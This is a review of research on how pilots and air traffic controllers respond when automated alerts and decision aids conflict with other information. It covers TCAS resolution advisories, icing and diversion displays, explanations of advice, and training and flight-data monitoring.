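EUROCONTROL suggests that pilots who train without advance warning of a resolution advisory (RA) react better on real flights. This is plausible, since real RAs come with little notice, and the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. But airlines that surprise their pilots in the simulator may also train them better in other ways. The pilots also described their training as it was at the time of the survey, up to five years after the RA.

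Of the pilots who described an RA that was not followed, 43% were not flying the aircraft at the time. Some of them may have been reporting a colleague's reasons, which they could have misunderstood. Pilots who made the decision themselves may also have reconstructed their reasons later. "I had the traffic in sight" is easy to remember and sounds more professional than "I was startled", whichever caused the delay.

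Pilots also chose whether to take part, in response to open invitations such as Flight Safety Foundation's *TCAS Resolution Advisory Safety Study* (2016). The survey shows no obvious excess of pilots with resolution advisories (RAs), who might have been keener to respond. At the European rate of one RA per 6,567 flight hours, a pilot flying 700 hours a year would expect about 0.53 RAs in five years, and the respondents reported at least 0.54 each. The survey could still include too few pilots who ignored an RA.

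Pilots may have under-reported unfollowed RAs in EUROCONTROL's survey. Of the 194 who admitted that an RA was not followed, 55 declined to say how many times this had happened. *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* found that 54% of 270 pilots lacked confidence that their employer would treat reports fairly, and so withheld safety information or reported it selectively. Their main reason was fear of reprisal. The anonymity of EUROCONTROL's survey should have reduced that fear, but pilots who reported not following an RA were still admitting to breaking a rule.

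### Discrepancies in safety databases

Researchers can also use reports that pilots and investigators wrote soon after an event, which depend less on distant memories. In *Review of Aviation Safety Databases to Identify Information Discrepancies*, Carstens, Carroll and colleagues (2020) searched four American databases: voluntary reports to a NASA-run system, voluntary reports from one major airline, NTSB accident records, and FAA accident and incident records.

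Half of the 56 discrepancies found were contradictions between sources. Information was incomplete or ambiguous in 39% and missing in 11%. According to Pittorie and colleagues' summary, pilots were more likely to investigate and change their course of action when sources contradicted each other, and less likely to notice a problem when information was incomplete, ambiguous or missing.

The 11% probably understates how often information is missing, because pilots can't report gaps they don't notice. In an experiment by Chen and Li, people responded to missing information much as they did when all their sources agreed. This resembles relying on a warning system when it is silent. Pilots can miss even open contradictions. In simulator tests by Carroll and others, Boeing 737 pilots noticed and investigated more conflicts when the tablet's information was more closely integrated into the instrument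 panel. A pilot whose tablet is out of view may therefore have many conflicts but report few of them.

According to the FAA, the NASA system is confidential and gives people who report some immunity from penalties. This encourages people to report mistakes, especially those that might otherwise be punished. The 56 cases show what kinds of discrepancy occur and how some pilots respond, but not how often discrepancies happen, because nobody counted the flights on which pilots resolved one without reporting it.

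### Controllers who expect their tools to be wrong

British controllers routinely deal with false warnings. Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield (2025, in *Trustworthy AI*) watched controllers at work in two operations rooms and spoke to 12 of them for about an hour each. One controller recalls a tool that predicted conflicts for an aircraft that the controller wanted to move to a higher altitude. "At least half" of the conflicts it showed were never real, and the controller had to "get good at weeding out" the false ones. Another says that 90% of what a tool does is "spot on", but remembers being caught out in particular situations and watches more carefully when they arise.

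These estimates are compatible. A tool can be right 90% of the time overall, because it correctly leaves many aircraft unflagged, and still be wrong in half of its warnings.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe controllers' knowledge of a tool's limits as a map of *trust contours*, the boundaries between situations where the tool is dependable and situations where it isn't. They argue that an imperfect tool can be useful and safe if controllers know where those boundaries lie. In their account, controllers find the boundaries by learning from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases need checking, by using their understanding of how the tool works, and by comparing it with other tools. Controllers are also trained never to base a decision on a tool alone.

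Wickens and colleagues found no evidence in the American conflict alert records that frequent false alerts led controllers to ignore true ones, which gives this argument some independent support.

### When operators misjudge the limits

People can be confident that they know a tool's limits and still be wrong. The students in Skitka's study misjudged how reliable their aid was, and many pilots at the airline involved in the Potomac collision did not know when TCAS stops giving resolution advisories.

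Most pilots understand that weather images from the ground update slowly, according to *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021). But this knowledge helps less when the label on an image understates the image's age, as it did before the Tennessee helicopter crash. Carroll and colleagues also report that pilots get little training in why weather sources disagree, partly because simulators do not reproduce weather information realistically.

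They give another example in which a pilot's knowledge helps but could be dangerous. A traffic display that uses data from the ground can show a "ghost", a false image of the pilot's own aircraft, 100 feet directly below. A pilot who knows this can recognise the alert as probably false when no other aircraft is near. But a real aircraft could appear in the same place, and the decision rule does not allow a pilot to ignore a collision warning just because it is probably false.

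Controllers using a conflict-detection tool can learn its limits more easily than pilots who receive RAs. Controllers see the tool's predictions throughout a shift and can often watch what the aircraft do next, whereas a pilot may get one RA in eight years. A controller planning a climb also has time to check a prediction. Procter and Rouncefield's argument is therefore much stronger for this kind of tool than for an alert that is rare and leaves only seconds to respond.

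Controllers probably know more about where a conflict-prediction tool warns too often than about where it misses a danger. A false warning appears on the screen, where they can examine it and discuss it with colleagues, but the tool shows them nothing when it fails to predict a conflict.

The interviews also cannot show how accurately controllers judge warnings. If half of 1,000 warnings are real, a controller who sorts 99% of them correctly will still dismiss about five real conflicts, which later checks, the short-range conflict alert or TCAS would then have to catch. A controller who sorts 99.9% correctly will dismiss about one real conflict in every 2,000 warnings. Both could honestly describe themselves as good at weeding out false warnings. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask controllers which warnings they would dismiss and compare the answers with what the aircraft did.

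Procter and Rouncefield did their research for Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS and two research partners are developing AI agents for air traffic control. In one possible arrangement, an agent would control the aircraft and a human would supervise the agent. British controllers must now spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield cite studies on the risk that supervisors will lose skills they no longer use, and these include the skills a controller needs to recognise when the agent is wrong.

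## Trials of displays that help operators compare assessments

British controllers learn from long experience when to doubt a conflict-prediction tool. A display could give operators some of that knowledge directly by showing how certain the system is, what data it used or what it left out. Researchers testing such a display have to make the system wrong sometimes, because otherwise a display that merely makes people agree with the system will look like a success.

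### Ice: showing the condition or the action

In-flight icing is a good test case because pilots find it hard to check an ice warning for themselves. Ice disrupts the airflow over the aircraft, but the effect depends on its shape, where it has formed and how much has broken off, so a pilot learns little from seeing how thick it is. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a system that would use the aircraft's response to its controls to estimate how far ice had reduced its performance and stability.

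Such a system can give false warnings. In simulations, Bragg and colleagues found that a long, gentle downdraught, part of an air wave 8 to 24 kilometres long, could reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice. A pilot in that downdraught might receive a false ice warning that the aircraft's behaviour seems to confirm.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The displays were accurate on some approaches but not others.

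The difference between the displays matters because ice on the wing and ice on the tail require almost opposite responses. The pilot should lower the nose and add power if the wing stalls, but pull back and raise the flaps if the tail stalls. A pilot who is told "ice on the tail" can compare that with how the controls feel, but a pilot who is told only "pull back" isn't told where the system suspects ice.

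Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without one when the aid was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was greatest with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. An inaccurate status display still did harm, probably because a pilot who accepts a wrong diagnosis will then choose the wrong response.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard seems too strict. Suppose a command display is 1 unit better than a status display when the system is right, because the pilot acts sooner, and 20 units worse when it is wrong. The command display is then the better choice if the system is right more than 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time. The required accuracy is lower for a collision warning with 25 seconds left, because acting sooner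 helps more, and higher for ice that builds up over several minutes.

### Confidence that changes with the case

Pilots who know only that an aid is usually right cannot tell whether to believe it in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that showed an icing aid's confidence level as it changed. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half saw the confidence level, and the other half knew only the aid's overall reliability.

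The pilots who saw the confidence level had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

An invented example shows why the reversals make sense. Suppose an aid that tells wing ice from tail ice is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time in clear cases and 65% in unclear ones. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad and the pilot has no other evidence, the pilot should follow the aid in both kinds of case, so the confidence level doesn't affect the first response. It does affect what the pilot should do next. Suppose the right response brings no visible improvement 20% of the time, and the wrong response brings none 90% of the time. If the aircraft doesn't improve, Bayes' rule gives these results:

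| What the pilot knows about the aid | Chance it was right before responding | Chance it was right after no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence in this case | 95% | 81% |
| Overall reliability only | 80% | 47% |
| Low confidence in this case | 65% | 29% |

A pilot who sees high confidence should persist, and one who sees low confidence should reverse. A pilot who knows only the overall figure has roughly even odds of choosing correctly, while the aircraft continues to lose performance.

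This benefit depends on the confidence level being accurate. An aid that shows a high confidence level when it is wrong would give the pilot a reason to continue a response that is making things worse.

### Alerts with more than one level

A *likelihood alert* builds the system's confidence into the alert itself, for example with one sound for a probable hazard and another for a possible one. The invented warning system from the discussion of probability and cost gave 2,093 alerts in 100,000 cases, of which 95 were correct. Suppose its designers divide them into two levels:

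| Alert | Hazard present | No hazard | Chance that the alert is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| "Possible" | 15 | 1,798 | 0.8% |

If ignoring a hazard is 50 times as bad as responding needlessly, as it might be for a storm, an operator should act when the chance of danger is above about 2%. The operator should then obey "probable" alerts but act on "possible" alerts only with further evidence. This policy does as much harm as 950 needless responses (200 actual needless responses plus 15 misses that each count as 50), compared with 1,998 for obeying every alert.

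If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, the operator should obey both alert levels. Ignoring the "possible" alerts would avoid 1,798 units of harm from needless manoeuvres but add 150,000 from missed hazards. A two-level collision warning could therefore be more dangerous than a single-level one if pilots took the lower level as permission to wait.

TCAS issues a traffic advisory before a resolution advisory because more time remains, not because the threat is less likely to be real. A pilot who reads a traffic advisory as "probably nothing" has misunderstood it.

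It isn't clear that alert levels based on likelihood help in practice. In Wickens and Colcombe's traffic task, student pilots did no better overall with an alert that had a middle level than with an on-off alert. An extra level gives operators one more thing to interpret, and the busiest operators have the least attention to give it.

### Explaining why an airport is the best choice

Other displays show the reasons for their advice. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested explanations from a NASA flight planner that recommends where to land when an aircraft cannot reach its destination. The planner uses weather, terrain, aircraft condition, runway length and other factors to estimate the risk of each runway within 200 nautical miles.

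Twelve airline pilots played the part of a ground operator who had to find runways for six aircraft at once, under time pressure. Each worked through six such scenarios, two with each version of the display:

- The basic version showed the recommended runway, its length, the type of approach and the distance.
- The second version added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%.
- The third version also gave the reasons for that figure, such as conditions on the way or during the approach.

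In all three versions, pilots could look up the weather reports and approach charts themselves and ask the planner to assess other runways. The best runway offered at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt for half of the aircraft, but only 40–65% for the other half.

Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave its reasons and least when it gave only a recommendation. They also checked it less. With the basic version, they looked up the weather or the approach chart for more than 60% of recommendations, compared with 28–44% for the other two versions. How often they looked at other runways depended on the risk as well:

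| Version | Looked at alternatives, low-risk aircraft | Looked at alternatives, high-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| With the chance of landing | 38% | 76% |
| With the chance and the reasons | 37% | 78% |

Most of the effect seems to have come from the percentage. Pilots could see from it which aircraft needed attention, and adding reasons barely changed how often they checked or explored. With the basic version, pilots looked for alternatives equally often for both groups of aircraft, so they had apparently not worked out which landings were risky.

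Sadler and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation on agreement, although they say in their summary that pilots agreed with the planner more when it explained its recommendations. Pilots accepted significantly fewer recommendations for high-risk aircraft (73–86%) than for low-risk ones (79–95%). When they rejected a recommendation for a high-risk aircraft, they chose a runway that the planner rated as even riskier. A pilot who sees "55%" may understandably feel that there must be a better option, even when none exists.

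The planner always recommended the option that was best by its own calculation, so the experiment can't show how explanations affect operators when a system is wrong. Pilots saved time here by checking less, but checking less would also have made them less likely to notice if the planner had used an outdated weather report.

Explanations don't always raise trust. Sadler and colleagues cite studies with mixed results, including one by Goritzlehner, Borst and others on automated advice to air traffic controllers, which found no effect. An explanation may also fail to make a system's reasoning clear. In an interview after the simulation, one pilot suggested improving the planner's decisions by using what was effectively its existing method.

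### Recommendations, continuous hints or both

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, did include a flawed recommendation. They built a tablet application that helps airline pilots choose where to divert, and divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight. All the pilots had a map and a table of nearby airports with runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. The rest differed:

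- *Neither*. The table appeared only after something went wrong, with no advice.
- *Recommendations*. After something went wrong, the application ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red marks showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- *Continuous support*. The table was available throughout the flight, with coloured marks on possible problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency, the marks changed to suit it. A crosswind of 16 knots might have no mark in normal flight and a red one after an engine failure. The application never recommended an airport.
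- *Both*. Pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Continuous support is meant to help pilots form their own view of the options before they need one, so that they can compare it with any recommendation they then receive. Pilots who see the recommendation first tend to start from it and look for reasons to reject it.

Each pilot flew three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the application sensibly favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, which 30 of the 32 pilots chose. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and the application favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to disagree, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred airports in Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no advice, because it was about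 ten minutes closer. The scenario therefore did not test how pilots respond to bad advice.

In the third scenario, Hamburg closed about an hour before landing, and the application recommended diverting to Hanover. Many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it, but the application did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

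| | Neither | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with neither | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |

Only the group with recommendations alone chose Hanover significantly more often than the group with no advice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support lets an application give recommendations with less over-reliance. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the groups were small. By the same statistical test, a difference at least as large as that between recommendations alone (6 of 8) and both kinds of support (3 of 8) would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

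The second row of the table shows a slightly different pattern. Two of the seven pilots without advice who avoided Hanover did so for reasons other than traffic, such as Berlin being closer. Pilots with both kinds of support mentioned traffic as often as pilots with neither, but those with only continuous support mentioned it almost as rarely as those with only recommendations. Continuous support alone evidently did not ensure that pilots would think of what the application had left out.

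The coloured marks may be part of the reason. The application marked some airports in red, including Berlin, because their runways were slightly wet. Pilots who didn't see the marks treated the wet runways as unimportant. Many of those who did see the marks agreed that the runways were safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. The display applied a different criterion from the pilots' own, as in Pritchett and Hansman's study of parallel approaches, but here the pilots were drawn towards the system's criterion even though their own was better.

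Recommendations saved less time than might be expected. After the engine failure, all three groups with support decided faster than the group without it, although the gain for recommendations alone fell just short of statistical significance. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided an average of 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, a difference that also fell just short of significance. Many of the pilots with both kinds had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so they used the recommendation only to confirm their choice, while pilots with recommendations alone had to check the advice from scratch. In the Hamburg scenario, which was not urgent, the groups took about equally long.

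Pilots can easily lose the benefit of this preparation. Securing the failed engine took them several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to reassess the airports. Before Hamburg closed, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, so their plans didn't suit the closure.

Afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without advice provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 didn't. Relatively few asked how the application worked out its ranking, but 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Knowing what the figures cover is probably more useful in a disagreement, because a pilot who learns that a figure leaves something out knows what to check.

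The pilots flew alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots, and the second might have mentioned the traffic. Because the order was fixed, the flawed recommendation always came after two good ones. This resembles real experience with a reliable system, but the results provide little evidence about pilots who have already seen the application make a mistake.

### Advice in the controller's own style

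Carl Westin and colleagues have studied whether controllers are more willing to accept advice that solves a traffic conflict the way they would, which the researchers call *strategic conformance*. In a simulation, they recorded controllers' own solutions and later replayed them, disguised as advice from a computer. At other times, they disguised a colleague's different but workable solution in the same way. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, though they also rejected some of them.

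When both solutions are safe, familiar advice has an advantage because the controller can understand it quickly and has less reason to dispute it. It is less clear that designers should aim for acceptance in general. Suppose a controller overlooks something important in 10% of conflicts. If an adviser makes mistakes equally often but independently, both will be wrong in only 1% of conflicts. If the adviser is modelled so closely on the controller that it makes the same mistakes, both will be wrong in 10%, and their agreement will reassure the controller each time.

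Some pilots in the diversion experiment created such agreement themselves. Pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations, and when the application did not recommend the airport they preferred, these pilots relaxed the criteria until it did. They then took the new recommendation as confirmation, although it mostly reflected their own edits. One pilot could not get the application to recommend the airport he preferred, and this made him reconsider.

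A better measure than acceptance is how well operators separate good advice from bad. Suppose that 95 of every 100 pieces of advice are good, and compare two invented displays:

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 90% | 80% | 89.5% |
| Display B | 80% | 20% | 77% |

Operators accept more advice with display A than with display B. For every 100 pieces of advice, operators using display B reject 9.5 more good ones but accept three fewer bad ones. Display B is therefore better if following bad advice is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting good advice. Researchers who include no bad advice in a trial can measure only how operators respond to good advice.

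A system can offer both familiar advice and an independent check. It could use its own data and rules to detect a conflict, then suggest a manoeuvre of the kind the controller usually prefers. Objections to the manoeuvre would then be less likely to make the controller doubt that the conflict is real.

### Forecasters who edit the machine's forecast

Pilots and controllers can usually only accept or reject an alert, but storm forecasters in the United States have tried a system that lets them change it. In trials at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma, described by Christopher Karstens and colleagues, software outlined storms, projected their paths and gave a first estimate of the chance of severe weather. A forecaster could leave a storm to the software, or take over and change the outline, movement or probability. Over several years, forecasters used the software's estimates more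 as the researchers improved them.

A forecaster's edit to an automated forecast shows what they disagree with. One who moves the storm's outline disagrees about where the storm is, while one who lowers only the probability accepts the location but thinks the storm is less dangerous. A pilot who ignores a resolution advisory leaves no such record. Researchers can also compare the original and edited forecasts with the weather that followed to find out whether forecasters' changes make forecasts better or worse.

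But editing takes time, and edits go out of date. If a forecaster corrects a storm's direction and the storm then turns, someone has to correct the forecast again, perhaps while several other storms are developing. Editing suits hazards that develop over tens of minutes but would be useless for a warning that allows 25 seconds.

### Hazards felt through a vest

Wang and colleagues tried to help operators notice hazards without giving them more to look at. Their 18 participants monitored a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. Up to three other vehicles or drones then converged on the monitored one from about 50 metres away. Participants watched four camera views, wore a vest that vibrated at a spot matching each hazard's direction, or did both. The screens were off when participants used only the vest.

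On the ground, hazards could come from eight positions, and vibrations on the back showed the direction. In the air, they could come from 14 positions at three heights, so vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the drone was above or below.

After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness and workload. Higher scores mean greater awareness or more workload:

| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
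|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ground | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Awareness, air | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Workload, ground | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, air | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Participants reported significantly greater awareness when they wore the vest, whether or not they also had the screens. They reported less awareness and more workload when monitoring the drone. However, the drone task had more hazard positions and a more complicated vibration code, so the difference may not be due to flight itself. In all six conditions, people who found the situation more demanding also reported more workload.

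Participants in the study felt better informed, but this does not mean that they were. They also reported the number, location and order of the hazards, but Wang and colleagues do not say how accurate these answers were. They cite earlier research in which scores on this questionnaire were linked more closely to people's confidence than to their knowledge. Someone using the vest without screens has good reason to feel confident in it, because there is nothing to contradict it.

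Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the vest improved awareness without increasing workload, but they also calculated that their test had little power to detect a difference.

A vest could help in a disagreement by showing the operator where to look. Someone who feels a vibration on the left but sees nothing there on the screen knows which view to check again. The researchers describe no false or missing vibrations, so the experiment did not test this. Participants also had little time to check anything. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle 50 metres away arrives in just over three seconds, and three one-second vibrations in a row would take up nearly all of that time. Participants could take as long as they liked to report what they had noticed, but a real supervisor could not.

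### One storm on two displays

A hypothetical disagreement shows how two of these displays might work in a cockpit. An airliner is flying at 480 knots when a system that uses ground radar forecasts a dangerous hailstorm on its route, 80 nautical miles and ten minutes ahead. The crew doubt the forecast because their own radar shows heavy rain 30 miles ahead and nothing behind it. Flying into the hail would be ten times as bad as a needless detour, so they should turn if the chance of hail on the route is above about 9%.

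The first display is a command display, which says "Turn right 20 degrees". The second is a form of continuous support. For the past half hour it has shown the weather ahead, and it now gives this information:

- The chance of hail on the route is 30%.
- The ground radar data are 12 minutes old.
- The storm is moving from left to right at 40 knots.
- Heavy rain may be hiding anything more than 30 miles away from the aircraft's own radar.

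Suppose first that the forecast is right. A crew who obey the command will avoid the storm, but pilots tend to trust their own radar, and the command gives them no reason to doubt it. The second display gives them one. If nothing blocked the aircraft's radar, it might miss such a storm 10% of the time and correctly show nothing 90% of the time when there was no storm. An empty screen would then reduce the chance of hail from 30% to about 4.5%, and the crew should carry on. If rain is blocking the radar, an empty screen is no evidence about what lies behind the rain, so the chance stays at 30% and the crew should turn.

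Now suppose there is a storm, but the system has put it in the wrong place because its software treats the 12-minute-old position as current. The storm has since moved 8 miles to the right and will move almost 7 more before the aircraft gets there, so the command to turn right could take the aircraft straight into it. A crew with the second display can work out that the storm will be about 15 miles to the right of its old position, and ask the controller for a route to the left.

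The second display requires more work from the crew, who have to notice the age of the data, do the arithmetic and realise how the rain is affecting their radar. They can probably manage this in ten minutes of cruise, but perhaps not in two minutes while preparing to land. The choice of colours also matters. If the rain is bright red and the age of the data is in small grey figures, the crew may look only at the rain, much as pilots in the diversion experiment looked at the wet runways.

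The data age shown on the display can also be wrong. If the data are really 20 minutes old, the storm will be another 5 miles to the right. A crew who turn left will still pass safely behind it, but a crew who rely on the stated age to pass just in front of a storm, or through a gap between two storms, may not be safe.

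## Rules, training and automatic action for settling a disagreement

A crew with only 25 seconds to act doesn't have time to work out which source to believe, as it could with a good display and ten minutes to compare two storm forecasts. Regulators, airlines and manufacturers therefore try to settle the disagreement in advance. They can make a rule about which source takes priority, train pilots until they respond correctly without debate, or let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

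### Why the resolution advisory outranks the controller

International rules require a pilot to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew report the RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that they are returning to their clearance. The controller may still tell the crew about other traffic, according to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide for airlines.

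Part of this rule existed before the Überlingen collision. A letter from ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, quotes training objectives from 1997 that told pilots to follow the RA if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. But ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, an older version of its flight procedures, allowed a captain to use "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Pilots could therefore find support in these documents for either obeying TCAS or doing something else.

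One argument for the rule is that TCAS has fresher data than the controller. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) explains that a controller's radar picture updates every 4 to 10 seconds, and the height it shows for a climbing or descending aircraft can be wrong by up to 500 feet. TCAS updates every second. It also works out a manoeuvre in less than a second, while a controller has to notice the conflict, think of a solution and say it over a busy radio.

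The stronger argument is that two TCAS units coordinate their commands with each other, but not with what a controller has told one of the crews. In one of the bulletin's cases, a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 were flying towards each other in cloud at about 7,000 feet. The controller, busy with another conflict, was late in telling the 737's crew to descend. TCAS then issued a climb command to the 737 and a descend command to the ATR. The ATR's crew obeyed and reported it, but the controller repeated his order to the 737, whose crew kept descending. TCAS then commanded the ATR to descend faster, which took it towards a third aircraft at 5,000 feet. EUROCONTROL calculates that the 737 and the ATR would have passed 600 feet apart vertically if both crews had followed their TCAS commands.

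This case also shows a weakness in the controller's half of the rule. A controller can stop giving instructions only after hearing and understanding the crew's report, which the crew may be too busy to make at once. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn that pilots may meanwhile assume that a controller who gives a conflicting order knows about the RA and has a better plan. The pilot's half is more reliable because it depends only on the RA, which the pilot has just heard.

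The case against the rule is that RAs can be wrong. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, but they accept that it can cause a near miss in some combinations of events. Always following the RA will therefore sometimes mean following the worse instruction. However, a crew with 25 seconds has little chance of recognising those cases. A crew that makes an exception also becomes unpredictable to the other crew, which may be relying on it to obey.

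### Exceptions to the rule

Stall warnings take priority over an RA, as do windshear and terrain warnings, during which TCAS stops giving RAs.

The general exception for danger to the aircraft requires more judgement. EUROCONTROL describes two incidents in which TCAS issued a climb RA to a Boeing 737 that was already at 37,000 feet, its maximum certified level. In the first, the pilot decided that the aircraft couldn't climb and descended instead, towards another aircraft that was correctly descending on its own RA. In the second incident, the pilot managed to climb only about 100 feet, but this added to the separation gained by the other aircraft's descent. If a pilot can't perform the commanded manoeuvre, staying level is safer than doing the opposite.

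### When the crew can see the other aircraft

In 2017, Londner and Moss described United States guidance that let a crew disregard a resolution advisory if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could keep clear of it. The FAA warned in its 2011 guidance, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that such a crew "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

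European rules make no such allowance, and they apply in clear weather as well as in cloud. EASA's *ACAS II* (2020), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that pilots could read some flight manuals as permission to disregard an RA because of what they saw. EASA recommended that manufacturers remove any such suggestion, because the aircraft in sight may not be the one that caused the RA, and pilots can misjudge even the right aircraft by eye.

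The case for letting crews ignore an alert is strongest on parallel approaches, where the crew may have watched the other aircraft for several minutes and obeying a climb command means abandoning the landing. In the invented example from the discussion of probability and cost, a crew could justify ignoring an alert only if the chance that they were watching the wrong aircraft was below about 1 in 450. If abandoning a landing is 20 times as bad as an ordinary needless manoeuvre, that limit rises to about 20 in 450, or 4.4%.

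A crew might meet that standard in daylight with only one aircraft nearby, but the helicopter crew over the Potomac had no realistic chance of doing so. Misjudging the correct aircraft's path also counts towards the limit, so a crew who do that 3% of the time can pick out the wrong aircraft only about 1.4% of the time without exceeding it.

In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, the pilot of a BAe 146, a small jet, had correctly identified a Boeing 747 by sight when he received a TCAS instruction to climb. The controller had described the 747 as 1,000 feet above him and climbing, but its crew had started to descend on their own RA. The descent was hard to see because the 747's nose was still pointing up. The BAe 146 pilot descended instead of climbing, to avoid the 747, and the aircraft passed about 100 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally.

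The bulletin also describes what is evidently the near miss over Japan in January 2001. One pilot descended against his RA, and his airline's procedures at the time gave manoeuvres based on sight priority over RAs. Both pilots could see the other aircraft, but they still passed with a reported vertical gap of only 10 metres. These cases show that misidentification is only part of the risk, though they don't show how often sight misleads pilots.

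### Teaching pilots to handle conflicting information

A rule helps only when someone has decided in advance which source should win. For many conflicts, such as two weather displays that disagree, no such rule exists. Carroll and colleagues drew on 51 publications, a survey and a simulator study to recommend what pilots should learn:

- *How each system works*, so that they know when its information is likely to be wrong.
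- *How to search for and compare evidence*. If a source is silent, the pilot should imagine that it contradicts the others and consider what to do in that case.
- *What a conflict looks like*. An instructor can show mocked-up displays on slides or alter a weather briefing so that it disagrees with the airport's recorded weather.
- *Common biases*, such as preferring action to inaction or giving most weight to whatever appears first or stands out most.
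- *How to check their own reasoning*. Before deciding, the pilot imagines acting on each source and considers what would happen if that source were wrong.

In one of their examples, a pilot is approaching an airport without a control tower. Another pilot reports by radio that he is five miles to the west, but the traffic display shows an aircraft five miles to the east and nothing to the west. The other pilot may have said "west" by mistake, or there may be two aircraft, one missing from the display and one whose pilot has not spoken. A pilot who settles on the first explanation will stop looking for a second aircraft.

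Carroll and colleagues did not test these recommendations together as a course, so the evidence covers only parts of them. In one experiment they cite, people who had experienced rare false alarms cross-checked more afterwards. In another, people who had seen a system fail trusted it less and used its information less. Skitka's training on automation errors helped students resist wrong instructions but did not help them notice events that the automation had not announced.

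More checking helps when a storm is ten minutes away but is harmful during a resolution advisory (RA). Pilots therefore need to learn which alerts to question and which to obey at once. Pilots can probably maintain both habits, since an instructor's direction to ignore warnings had no significant effect on their later responses in the simulator experiment.

### Practising the resolution advisory

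IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend simulator training for RAs that covers every type of command and, if possible, surprises pilots. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a recommendation that pilots practise at least every three years. Real RAs are so rare that pilots would get most of their experience with them in the simulator.

Gaps in this training may lead pilots to manoeuvre against an RA. In 2016, two turboprops near Sudbury, Canada, came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude after both crews received RAs. The first RA command to one captain was to maintain vertical speed, but simulator training at one of the two airlines covered only climb and descend commands and their reversals. The captain, who was probably unfamiliar with the command, manoeuvred against it and reduced the vertical separation. Company procedures permitted the manoeuvre, so better training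 alone might not have prevented it.

Designers can sometimes remove the need for training. An older version of TCAS used the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some crews misunderstood it and did the opposite. According to FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the current version uses "Level off, level off" instead. A pilot who misunderstands an ambiguous command may not need more training, although the British CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* notes that deficient crew training was blamed for several early problems with these systems.

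### Checking responses from flight data

Pilots who respond too weakly to an RA often don't know it, so they have no reason to change. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that airlines use *flight data monitoring*, the routine analysis of data from aircraft recorders, to find these cases:

1. Software searches the data from each flight for RAs.
2. An analyst checks whether the crew reported the RA, how quickly they responded and whether they reached the required vertical speed.
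3. If the response was poor, a safety manager watches an animation of the flight with both pilots, preferably with a training captain present.
4. The pilots receive extra training if they need it.

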